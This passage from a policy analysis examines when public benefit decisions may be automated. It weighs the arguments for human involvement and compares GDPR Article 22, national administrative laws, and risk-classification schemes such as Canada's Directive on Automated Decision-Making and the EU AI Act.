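Critics reply that people probably make more mistakes than machines do. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examined four possible grounds for a legal right to a human decision and found that none justified a general one. In one of his examples, the city of Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement in 2018 and found far fewer defective pipes.

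Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, defends this position in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, arguing that machine-learning tools often produce fewer false positives and false negatives than most human decision-makers. He adds that engineers can in principle correct a biased model mathematically, while bias in people is very hard to remove. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects due process, privacy and equality.

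Human decisions can be extremely inconsistent. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag compared the asylum decisions of American immigration judges. In the Miami court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Differences between the applicants can hardly explain a gap that wide, so the outcome depended heavily on which judge heard the case.

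These figures measure inconsistency, though, and are weak evidence of accuracy, because nobody knows what the correct rate was. A model trained on both judges' rulings might settle on a rate between theirs and treat everyone alike without being right. Robodebt was consistent, but its errors all fell on people with irregular earnings, whereas the errors of fifty careless officials would be scattered.

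A supervisor who is less accurate than the machine overall can still correct some of its errors by using information it lacks. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom an automated background check wrongly flagged when she applied for housing assistance. A conscientious official looked into the result and found the mistake. That official might well have done worse than the software across a thousand applications and still have been right about hers. The evidence on whether reviewers usually do this well is not encouraging.

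### Someone must answer for the decision

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation, which CLAD cites, makes an argument about responsibility that does not depend on error rates. It holds that states should always be able to attribute responsibility for an AI system to a natural person or an existing legal entity. People may rely on a system, but they cannot transfer their ultimate responsibility to it.

1. Whoever exercises public power over people must answer to them for it, by explaining the decision and accepting the consequences if it was wrong.
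2. A machine cannot do this. It has no duties and loses nothing by a mistake.
3. Therefore a person or an institution must remain responsible for every decision.

CLAD's accountability principle reaches a similar result by making everyone involved in designing and using a public system answerable for its proper operation.

But attaching a name to a decision may achieve very little. Nevada planned a system that reads the transcripts and evidence in unemployment appeals and recommends a ruling. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025), the aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign it. The referee would then be formally responsible for an analysis that software produced, after having very little time to disagree with it. If the ruling is wrong, the state can blame the referee without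 changing the system.

The argument is better read as placing responsibility at a more senior level. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, distinguishes understanding the reasons for a decision from being able to identify the official or institution responsible for it. Accountability requires both. This suggests that the city should put a named senior official in charge of the benefit system, someone who can explain its rules and has the power to switch it off. The city, as a legal body, can pay compensation even if no official read the claim.

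Robodebt shows how slowly people can be held to account, even when those responsible are known. The royal commission referred individuals to other authorities in a sealed chapter of its report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) began investigating them in April 2025 and reported in March 2026, more than six years after the scheme ended.

### Being heard by a person

The argument from dignity starts from the premise that a government owes people respect as individuals with their own reasons. On this view, respect includes listening to those reasons before doing someone serious harm, and software can process a statement but cannot listen to it in the relevant sense. If so, a person facing a serious decision against them should be able to put their case to a human being.

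Huq disputes that human officials are more respectful. In a crowded benefits office, an applicant may have to reveal debts, illness or a failed marriage to a stranger who is in a hurry and perhaps dislikes them. Many would find a machine less humiliating because it does not judge them in that way. He suspects that the wish for a human may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" that later generations will not share. Coglianese adds that eBay settles disputes automatically, and that customers who have used its tool are more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute. Some claimants now wait years for a human decision, and he can imagine people one day demanding a right to a machine decision instead.

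The eBay comparison is not very persuasive, because a dissatisfied customer can shop elsewhere but a household has only one city to ask for housing benefit. Still, Huq is right that contact with an official can be degrading, and the argument has to allow for people who would rather avoid it.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to justifying machines by the failings of people. They argue that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of error rates leaves out. An official who refuses a claim can at least understand what the refusal means for a family with children. That understanding may not change the result, and not every official will care, but it seems to be part of what people want when they ask to speak to someone.

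Letting people choose to deal with a human addresses most of these points better than a compulsory interview would. The White House's 2022 "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" proposed that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate". A household that dreads the benefits office could then stay with the software, while one that needs to explain something could ask for a person.

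### Individual justice where the law leaves a choice

The city's rules might, for example, allow it to pay a household's full rent in cases of "exceptional hardship". Lawmakers use phrases like this because they cannot foresee every situation, which is a fairly simple argument for involving a human in the decision.

1. The law gives officials discretion so that they can respond to circumstances nobody listed in advance.
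2. A system responds only to the factors that its designers or its training data supply.
3. Therefore, where the law leaves discretion, a person must consider the case.

The claim about what systems respond to still holds for hand-coded rules and simple risk scores, but not for language models. A language model can read a letter from an applicant who missed a deadline while nursing a dying parent and treat the reason as relevant, although no programmer mentioned it. An official with fifteen minutes may read the same letter less carefully. Human discretion also led two judges in Miami to treat Colombian applicants differently, which did not look much like individual justice.

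A benefit calculation has a right answer, but whether nursing a parent is "exceptional" enough to justify €200 more a month often has several lawful answers, and somebody must decide how much weight to give the hardship. A model can predict what past officials would have done, or propose an answer with good reasons, but making it more accurate does not settle the choice when there is no single correct answer.

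Even defenders of automation concede much of this. Huq would keep machines out of decisions that involve moral judgements, and Coglianese makes exceptions for one-off circumstances and fundamental value choices. They therefore disagree with the charters less than the titles of their articles suggest. The disagreement is mostly about high-volume decisions with plenty of past data, and Huq counts welfare among these. Robodebt also belongs in this category, since working out what a person earned in a fortnight involves no discretion.

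### The democratic basis of public power

A democratic argument concerns where the authority to decide comes from.

1. Public power is legitimate only if voters can trace it to people whom they elect, or to officials whom those people control.
2. A system that fills gaps in the law makes choices of public policy, for instance about how much risk of fraud justifies an investigation.
3. If no elected or appointed person understands and controls those choices, voters cannot trace them to anyone.
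4. Therefore people within that chain of authority must keep control of the system.

CLAD hints at this when it puts the democratic values at stake first among the matters that a national AI strategy should address.

Automation could also strengthen the chain. A council that changes its benefit rule depends on every caseworker to read the memo and follow it, while a change to the software takes effect everywhere the same night. Caputo also expects AI to make agencies easier to oversee. Their work is technical and their records are enormous, but AI could explain the technical parts in plain terms and let courts, legislators and the public query the whole record with little effort.

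That second benefit is real, but it depends on overseers having the tools and the access. The faithful execution of orders is more worrying. When thousands of officials must apply a policy by hand, each has a chance to notice that it is unlawful, to complain or to delay. Software removes those chances. In Robodebt, according to the Attorney-General's Department, public servants went to remarkable lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings. The commission recommended better ways for frontline staff to be heard when new programmes are designed. Voters had elected those ministers, so the chain of authority was intact, but the scheme was unlawful. Caputo treats legality as the other half of accountability, alongside democratic control.

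Governments also have to keep control of a model after launch. A supplier's update might make the city's model refuse more claims from self-employed people, which amounts to a new benefit rule that no councillor voted for. Caputo proposes that some changes to a model should trigger the same legal process as amending the rule it applies. This would matter at scale because American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them "high-impact".

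### What changes as the machines improve

Progress in AI affects these arguments very differently, and it could weaken the argument from error correction most. Suppose the city's system gets 1% of its 100,000 claims wrong, and officials who review every claim catch 40% of the mistakes but also overturn 0.2% of the correct decisions. They fix 400 errors and introduce about 200, so the review helps. If a better system got only 0.1% of claims wrong, the same officials would fix 40 errors and still introduce about 200, and households would be better off without the review.

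This is a problem for CLAD, whose sentence relies only on harm. Its reference to extreme risk is more convincing than its reference to damage in general, because even an accurate system can fail all at once, for example if a faulty update stops every payment on the same night. Someone who watches the totals and can halt the system is therefore useful even if individual errors are very rare.

| Argument | Weakens as accuracy rises? | Needs a person in every case? |
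|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Yes, except for rare large failures | No, if monitoring and samples reveal the errors |
| Someone must answer | No | No; needs an identifiable owner with power over the system |
| Being heard | Only slightly | No; needs a person on request before serious harm |
| Individual justice | Partly, as systems read circumstances better | Yes, where the law leaves a real choice |
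| Democratic basis | No | No; needs control over rules and changes |

Only the argument from individual justice requires a person's involvement in every case that calls for discretion. The other arguments support human control somewhere in the process, which is all that CLAD's wording requires. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from European law. It finds that this right has failed in all its aims, from accuracy to dignity, and argues that the law should not rely on a human in the loop alone to foster human agency.

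This would take the city much less staff time than reading every claim. At 15 minutes a claim, full review takes 25,000 hours a year. If 2,000 claims raise a question of hardship, officials would need 500 hours to decide them. If another 2,000 households facing a refusal ask to speak to someone, at 45 minutes each, that would add 1,500 hours. A random check of 2,000 more claims would add 500. The total would be 2,500 hours, a tenth of the time for full review, plus the time of the people who monitor the system and answer for it. The remaining 94,000 households would receive a decision that no official had read, and whether the city may lawfully do that depends on the applicable statutes.

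## Legal tests for when a public decision may be fully automated

Whether a city may send out decisions that no official has read depends on its country. Cities in Spain and Germany must follow the GDPR and national administrative law. Brazil has a looser rule, and the United Kingdom loosened its own in 2025. Lawmakers and courts in these countries ask some or all of five questions.

1. Did the decision come solely from automated processing?
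2. Does it have legal effects, or effects about as serious?
3. Does a statute authorise it?
4. Does the law leave officials discretion?
5. Does the system learn?

The first two questions determine whether the special rules on automated decisions apply at all. If the answer to either is no, the household can rely only on the ordinary law on data protection and appeals. Finland uses all five questions, while Brazil's data protection law uses little more than the first two.

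### Article 22 of the GDPR

Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Levitina (2024), in *Los seres humanos en la toma de decisiones automatizada*, reads the article as a general prohibition, so a person has to review the case before the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice takes the same view, although the word "right" suggests that a household must object first. The city therefore can't automate everything and wait for complaints.

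Awarding or refusing housing benefit has legal effects, and Article 22 covers both decisions. A flag that sends a household's file to a fraud inspector is harder to classify. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records from several agencies to select people for welfare fraud investigations. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague found that a SyRI risk report had no direct legal consequence but significantly affected a person's private life. The court struck down the legislation behind SyRI on human rights grounds and left open whether Article 22 applied.

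The prohibition has three exceptions. A body may fully automate a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. The city needs a statute because it can hardly use the first two exceptions. A benefit is not a contract, and consent means little when the alternative is to go without help with the rent.

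This makes the household's protection depend heavily on the national legislature. When full automation is based on a contract or consent, Article 22 guarantees the person human intervention after the decision, a chance to express their view and a way to contest the result. When a statute authorises the automation, the article requires "suitable measures" without listing them. Levitina describes the three guarantees as applying wherever full automation is allowed. That reading is closer to the GDPR's explanatory recitals than to the article itself, so a city should check which safeguards its national statute provides.

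A fully automated decision may use health data and other sensitive categories of data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and with safeguards in both cases. This further restriction affects many of the city's housing claims, which often mention a disability.

### When a score counts as the decision

In SCHUFA (C-634/21), a loan case decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on whether producing a score, like the city's 0.83, can itself be a decision.

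SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman credit after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated the score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

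The court rejected that argument in roughly these steps.

1. "Decision" is a broad term and can include the result of calculating a probability.
2. SCHUFA produced the probability by profiling, which is automated processing.
3. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The score therefore affected the woman significantly.
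4. If only the lender's refusal counted, she would fall into a gap. The lender could not explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

Producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The agency that produces the score must then qualify for one of the three exceptions.

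Suppose a regional data office scores households and passes the results to the city, which refuses nearly everyone who scores above 0.8. By the court's reasoning, the data office would be making automated decisions even though it never writes to a household. Extending the ruling to this case is plausible but not certain, because it concerned private contracts. The outcome is even less clear if the city runs the model itself. With only one organisation involved, a court would probably ask directly whether the city's officials decide anything.

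The court also gave no figure for "strongly". If officials refuse 97 of every 100 high-scoring households, they may be copying the score, or they may have checked each file properly and found that the score was usually right. A court can't tell which from the refusal rate alone, so it would need to know what the officials looked at before they decided.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU data law. It would have replaced the right in Article 22 not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing with a rule permitting such decisions only in the three listed situations. The list was almost the same, but the change matters because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and they have less reason to read a list of permitted uses that way.

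The Commission also wanted to relax the contract exception so that a company could call full automation "necessary" even if a human could make the same decision. This would help lenders and insurers far more than a benefits office, which relies on the exception for automation authorized by statute.

Europe's data protection regulators objected to the amendment and wanted to keep the prohibition in principle as the Court of Justice had clarified it, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. The amendment then went through several versions in the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate (it is unrelated to the Council of Europe). *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the first compromise draft, from February 2026, left the change out. By 21 May, a redraft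 of the change was under negotiation again. In that version, the Council of the EU (2026) restored the words "right not to be subject to" and again set out the safeguards for contracts and consent.

Member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) explains in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament also has a position, and that its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl (2026) expects Parliament's position in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The original Article 22 therefore remains in force, and a city planning its benefit system now should plan for it.

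### Statutes and discretion

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Section 35a does not itself give that permission, so the city would have to find another statute or regulation that does.

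German lawyers distinguish discretion (*Ermessen*), which is a choice about what to do once the conditions are met, from a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*), which is room to judge whether the conditions are met at all. The word "may" typically signals discretion, while courts recognise a margin of assessment only in special cases such as examinations. If the city "may" pay a household's full rent in cases of exceptional hardship, section 35a rules out full automation. If it "must" pay in such cases, a German court would usually treat hardship as a question with one right answer that it can review in full, and section 35a would not rule it out. This is slightly odd, because hardship is equally difficult for software to assess in both cases.

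An actual German housing benefit would fall under a different provision, because the country's social code has its own procedural rules. Section 31a of the code's tenth book allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also take account of relevant facts that the applicant reports and the automatic procedure would miss. A benefit form could easily include a free-text field for such facts, like the designated field on German tax returns, where entering an explanation is enough to bring an official into the case.

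Finland adopted its rules after the deputy parliamentary ombudsman found in 2019 that the tax authority's automated decisions lacked a proper legal basis. Amendments to the Administrative Procedure Act took effect in May 2023 and give public authorities a general permission to automate decisions. An authority must first identify which kinds of cases need individual consideration. It may automate the rest, and it may also automate the final step of a case that needs judgement once an official has made that judgement. For example, a caseworker could decide that nursing a dying parent counts as hardship and leave the software to calculate and issue the award.

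The Finnish permission requires an authority to test and document the system, adopt a formal decision to deploy it and publish that decision before using it. A person who disagrees with the outcome must generally be able to request a free administrative review. These duties involve more work than Germany's one-sentence rule, but they make it much clearer what the city has to do.

Spanish law focuses on who is responsible for an automated decision. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 defines an automated administrative action as one that an administration carries out entirely by electronic means, without the direct intervention of a public employee. Before taking such action, the administration must designate the bodies that specify, program, maintain, supervise and, where appropriate, audit the system, and the body responsible for it if someone appeals. This fits the argument that someone must answer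 for a decision, but the article sets no test for whether a decision involves discretion. Catalonia's law on administrative procedure is stricter and permits automation only for acts that an administration can program using objective criteria.

Article 41 alone probably does not satisfy the GDPR. It describes how an administration should organise its automated decisions but contains hardly any safeguards for the people they affect. A Spanish city would have a stronger legal position if a specific benefits law authorised the automation and added a right to human review.

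### Systems that learn

France's Constitutional Council considered learning systems in June 2018, when it reviewed a law that widened the use of fully automated administrative decisions (decision 2018-765 DC). It upheld the provision on several conditions. An automated decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the person affected must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The system may not use sensitive data.

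The Council also required a public body to understand its algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. A public body therefore may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation.

This still allows some machine learning, although some commentators describe it as a ban. A city can train a model on past claims, freeze it so that it no longer changes, test it and approve it for use. A model that adjusted itself every night to the latest claims would not qualify unless officials approved each change. A frozen model would still have to pass the explanation test. A glass-box model with ten readable factors probably could, but a deep neural network would be less likely to.

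Finland's rule is stricter on this point because it requires automated decisions to follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance from the applicable law. A statistical model that finds its own patterns in past claims does not qualify, even if it is frozen. It might help sort incoming claims, but it could not decide them.

Whether a system learns is a crude measure of how dangerous it is, since Robodebt involved neither learning nor discretion. Australian social security law allowed computer programs to make decisions. The scheme could have passed most of the five tests and still have been unlawful, because authority to automate a decision never includes authority to apply the wrong rule.

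### Permission with rights afterwards

Brazil has no general prohibition on fully automated decisions. Article 20 of its data protection law, the *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, gives people a right to request a review of decisions that affect their interests and were made solely by automated processing. A city could therefore automate a decision and review it only if an affected person asks.

The law also does not require a person to carry out the review. The original 2018 text did, but a presidential measure removed that requirement before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change. When a household disputes its award, software may therefore carry out the review. This is hard to reconcile with the human supervision that the Ibero-American Charter recommends, though the Charter is voluntary. In December 2024 the Brazilian Senate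 passed an AI bill with a right to human review for high-risk systems and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions have applied since February 2026. An organisation may now fully automate a significant decision that uses no sensitive data if it tells the person about the decision, lets them make representations, provides human intervention on request and allows them to contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data remain subject to restrictions much like the European ones.

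The argument for this approach is that most households with a correct award don't want to wait for an official to check it. A right to a human on request directs staff time to cases where someone has noticed a problem. Its weakness is that it relies on people noticing. A household that receives €190 instead of €340 because the tax register still lists an old job may assume that the city is right, and people who are ill or afraid of officials are perhaps the least likely to ask for a human.

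### The same city under three laws

Suppose the city has 15,000 claims that include health data, in addition to its 2,000 hardship claims. The table shows how Germany's general rule in section 35a, the French rules and the new British rules would apply. The German and French columns show the results if the city also meets Article 22.

| Type of claim | Germany | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
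| Ordinary calculation by written rules | Yes, if another law permits it | Yes, with notice and a human on appeal | Yes, with safeguards on request |
| City "may" pay more for hardship | No | Only under criteria set in advance | Data law allows it, but a rigid rule may breach public law |
| Calculation using health data | Only for substantial public interest, with safeguards, or with consent | No | Broadly as in Germany |
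| Model that revises its own rules | Not mentioned in section 35a; the city must still apply the benefit law correctly | No, unless the city controls and validates the changes | Yes, with safeguards on request |

Under section 35a, officials in the German city must decide the hardship claims, which takes 500 hours. The city can automate the other 98,000 claims if its benefits law includes adequate safeguards for health data.

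In France, the Constitutional Council accepted that an algorithm alone may assess someone's situation, as long as the public body defines the rules and criteria in advance. The city could therefore list medical costs above €300 a month as a form of hardship and let the software award the extra money. The applicant who missed a deadline while nursing a parent would get nothing, because the list does not cover that, and would have to appeal to reach a person. Officials must also handle all 15,000 claims with health data, even if the calculation is trivial, which takes 3,750 hours at 15 minutes each.

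A British council could automate the ordinary claims without needing a special data protection exception. For hardship claims, an older rule of English public law forbids an authority with discretion from refusing to listen to someone who has something new to say. A council would break this rule if it used software that reads only fixed fields. It might comply if the software could read a letter, but English courts have had little occasion to decide whether that counts as listening.

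Germany thus reserves human attention for decisions that involve discretion, France for decisions that use sensitive information, and the United Kingdom mostly for cases where the person affected asks for it. All three countries could claim to be protecting individuals from machines, but the German rule follows most directly from the argument about individual justice. The French rule protects privacy but requires a great deal of staff time for claims that simple arithmetic could settle.

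### A signature that changes nothing

All of these rules depend on whether a decision is fully automated, and the simplest way to avoid them is to add a person. An official who approves 400 refusals in a four-hour morning has 36 seconds for each. If this approval counts as human involvement, the city avoids Article 22 without changing any outcomes.

Philosophers and lawyers who define human involvement by cause and effect would count an official who must sign each letter before it goes out as in the loop. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define a human in the loop as someone without whose contribution the process cannot produce a decision. A compulsory signature meets that definition "however routine" it is. They add that being in the right position does not make the person's oversight effective. "Solely" is therefore a poor legal test if a court reads it literally,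 because a literal reading tests only whether a person was necessary, not whether the person thought about the case.

Levitina explains that European regulators, in their 2017 guidelines on Article 22, warned against superficial human participation that serves only to get around the rules. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider several sources of information, not just the system's output. An official who can see only the score and an "approve" button would meet neither requirement.

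Courts have taken a similar approach. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic and applied Article 22. Under SCHUFA, an organisation also cannot avoid the article by relying strongly on a score that another organisation produced.

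Under the British statute, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. This is clearer than Article 22, which relies on guidelines and case law for the same idea. However, ministers may issue regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a future government could require real review or accept little more than a signature.

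Spain's definition is the easiest to evade. Article 41 covers only actions in which no public employee intervenes directly, and on a literal reading almost any click would be an intervention. A Spanish city that requires an employee's click would avoid the duty to name a body responsible for the system, unless a court examined whether the employee had really intervened. The GDPR would still apply, with the stricter European reading of "solely".

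Token review can leave a household worse off than open automation. In France, a person who receives an openly automated decision is told that an algorithm made it and can bring an administrative appeal that an algorithm alone cannot decide. In the United Kingdom, they can ask for human intervention. If the city convinces everyone that an official made the original decision, the household loses these rights and has only the usual appeal. This gives the city a reason to employ a few officials to sign decisions quickly, which costs it little.

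The household's main difficulty is proof, because it does not know how long the official spent on its file or what was on the screen. It could ask how often officials override the system, but a rate of one in a thousand might mean careless reviewers or a very good system. The household would learn more from how long officials spend on each case, whether they have access to the underlying documents, and whether they can depart from the result without a supervisor's permission. The city holds all of this evidence, so courts should make the city prove that its review is real.

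Some systems fall outside even a strict reading of "solely". In a case that Levitina also cites, the British Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applications by risk, partly by nationality, and suspended it after accusations of "entrenched racism". Caseworkers still decided the applications, but the tool influenced how much scrutiny each applicant got. A rule about fully automated decisions does little to protect an applicant whose file is already labelled high-risk when it reaches even a conscientious official.

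The GDPR makes organisations responsible for their automated decisions but sets no standard for the quality of human ones. Levitina therefore proposes that organisations set qualifications and performance standards for human reviewers and keep evaluating whether the reviewers' control works, including when a system only supports a decision. Lawmakers can also avoid making protection depend on whether a decision is "solely" automated. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems whether or not an official signs off on the decision, so the main point of dispute becomes whether a system is classified as high-risk.

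## How risk levels decide how much supervision is required

A government that grades AI systems by risk assesses how much harm a system could do, whether or not an official signs its decisions. The authority or the supplier gathers facts about the system, uses them to assign a risk level, and looks up the supervision that level requires.

To assign a risk level to the city's housing-benefit software, suppose it has two parts. A calculator works out each award from written rules. A model trained on past claims scores each household's risk of fraud or error, and the software refuses any claim that scores above 0.8. Together the two parts refuse 20,000 of the 100,000 claims a year.

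### The Ibero-American levels

In section 5.3 of the Charter, CLAD asks each country to write a risk classification into its own law. It wants lawmakers to consider:

- how far an authority can reverse the decision
- what other ways there are to reach it
- what those alternatives cost
- how complex, efficient and effective they are in technical, administrative and social terms

Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. If the city underpays a household by €150 a month for half a year, it can pay back the €900, but that won't restore a flat the household has lost in the meantime. The remaining factors concern whether the city could manage without the system. About fourteen officials could read every claim instead, but that would be expensive. CLAD doesn't specify whether an expensive alternative makes the system more acceptable. It also gives the factors no weights and leaves out the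 probability of harm.

CLAD defines the three risk levels mostly by listing uses. Low-risk systems, such as those that recommend content or generate video, are acceptable if people know what they are dealing with and can decide whether to continue. High-risk systems can directly harm fundamental rights, safety or privacy, and CLAD's examples include health, education, employment, border control and the courts. Extreme-risk systems, including facial recognition, the manipulation of vulnerable groups and social scoring, are "non acceptable". But CLAD also recommends human rights guarantees in national law at this level, which suggests that it does not simply want a ban.

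Housing benefit is very probably high-risk. The English list includes "public utilities", a phrase the translators use elsewhere for CLAD's *servicios públicos* (public services), so it probably covers more than water and electricity. CLAD labels the high-risk level "acceptable/non acceptable" but gives no test for telling the two apart. Presumably the factors are meant to distinguish them.

The city would have to classify and record its system, and assess it before launch and throughout its life. CLAD considers these assessments especially important if a system's self-learning hinders human oversight. Such a system may change within months of being tested.

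None of the risk levels requires a particular form of human involvement. CLAD's general requirement for human monitoring still applies, but a high-risk system could have either an official deciding every claim or one person watching a dashboard.

### Severity and probability in the ASEAN Guide

The ASEAN Guide uses a matrix adapted from Singapore's national framework to match human involvement to risk. An organisation rates the severity and probability of harm, then chooses whether to have a person in, on or out of the loop (the Guide says "over" instead of "on"). The Guide suggests keeping a person in the loop when both ratings are high and leaving people out when both are low. It leaves mixed cases to the organisation's judgement.

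The city would probably rate severity as high, because a wrong refusal can lead to rent arrears and eviction. Probability is less clear, because if 1% of claims are decided wrongly, each household faces a small risk but the city is almost certain to make many errors a year. A manager who considers each claim separately might accept a person on the loop, while one who considers the whole year would want a person in the loop.

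The matrix works better if the city applies it to types of decision. The city could keep a person in the loop for the 20,000 refusals, which would take 5,000 hours at 15 minutes each, and put officials on the loop for the 80,000 awards.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada belongs to none of the regional groups, but its scheme is the most exact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to grade a system before using it. The directive applies to about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. These do not include the Canada Revenue Agency or cities, so applying the directive to the housing-benefit city means treating it as a federal department.

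The directive applies even if a human signs off on the decision. It covers software that reads benefit applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer, as well as software that produces a score. Systems that only automate calculations or apply clear criteria from a statute are exempt. The directive therefore covers the city's risk model but not its calculator. It would probably have covered Robodebt's income averaging too, since no statute prescribed it.

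The department then answers the 65 risk questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The last column below gives invented scores for the city.

| Area | What the questions cover | Maximum points | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, people served, legal authority | 22 | 13 |
| System | Capabilities, developer, who is accountable | 17 | 10 |
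| Algorithm | Whether it can be explained, whether it learns in use | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | Type of administrative decision | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | Rights, health, income, reversibility, duration | 52 | 27 |
| Data | Personal information, security, quality | 55 | 31 |
| Total | | 169 | 92 |

1. The city divides 92 by 169 and gets 54%.
2. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75% and Level IV to 100%, so the system is at Level III.
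3. At Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. At Levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement.

The department then answers another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, about what it has done to address the risks, such as consultation, audit trails, data checks and a route for complaints. If it earns at least 80% of those points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The city's 92 becomes about 78, or 46%, and the system drops to Level II. It seems generous to let these measures remove the human decision altogether. Good records and a working complaints process make errors easier to correct, but the household stands to lose just as much money as before.

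The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The proposal for that amendment, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the division between Levels II and III and described the human role in more detail. At the lower levels, people would take part in quality assurance and could override the system. At the upper levels, they would also review its recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness.

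Real benefit systems can score far below the invented score of 92. A system that helps organise the employment insurance workload scored 30 points in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. That put it at Level I, so its decisions did not require direct human involvement. A second Government of Canada assessment, of a system for reducing the employment insurance backlog, also allowed decisions without direct human involvement, but required an explanation for anyone refused a benefit.

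### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The AI Act classifies systems without using a points score. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list, unless it qualifies for an exemption. Some products with safety functions are high-risk by another route, which rarely concerns a benefits office. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the procedure but are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

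The city's system goes through four steps.

1. *Is it an AI system?* The legal definition requires software that infers how to produce its outputs from the input it receives. The risk model does. A calculator that only executes rules written by people does not, so it falls outside the AI Act, as Robodebt would have.
2. *Is the purpose on the list?* Annex III sets out uses in eight areas, including education, policing, migration and justice. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The AI Act's recitals mention housing assistance.
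3. *Does an exemption apply?* A listed system can escape if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human assessment, or only prepares for an assessment. No exemption is available if the system profiles people. Scoring a household for fraud risk from its personal data is profiling, so the model stays high-risk.
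4. *What follows?* Under Article 14, the provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

Adding an official at the end does not change the result of step two. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose, and it treats oversight as a duty that follows from the high-risk label, not a way to avoid it. Human involvement can matter at step three, but only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory. So a token signature would not exempt the city here, even though it might get the city around the GDPR.

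If a supplier markets general-purpose software, such as a chatbot, for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the software's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's sales material promotes them. If the supplier did exclude them and the city adapts the software to assess claims anyway, the city may take on the provider's duties.

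Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It doesn't require an official to decide each claim, so a person on the loop could satisfy the Act, although the GDPR may still require more. Canada's Level III is stricter in this respect than the EU's high-risk class.

The EU has also postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities' older systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. A household that applies in 2029 could therefore still be assessed by an older risk model that doesn't yet have to comply.

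### HUDERIA and the five results

The Council of Europe has its own method, HUDERIA, for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the method in November 2024 as non-binding guidance, which states can use to meet the Framework Convention's duty to manage risk. An assessor studies the system's context, consults people it may affect, rates the possible harms and draws up a plan to reduce them. The ratings depend on how severe each harm is, how many people it would affect, whether it is reversible and how likely it is.

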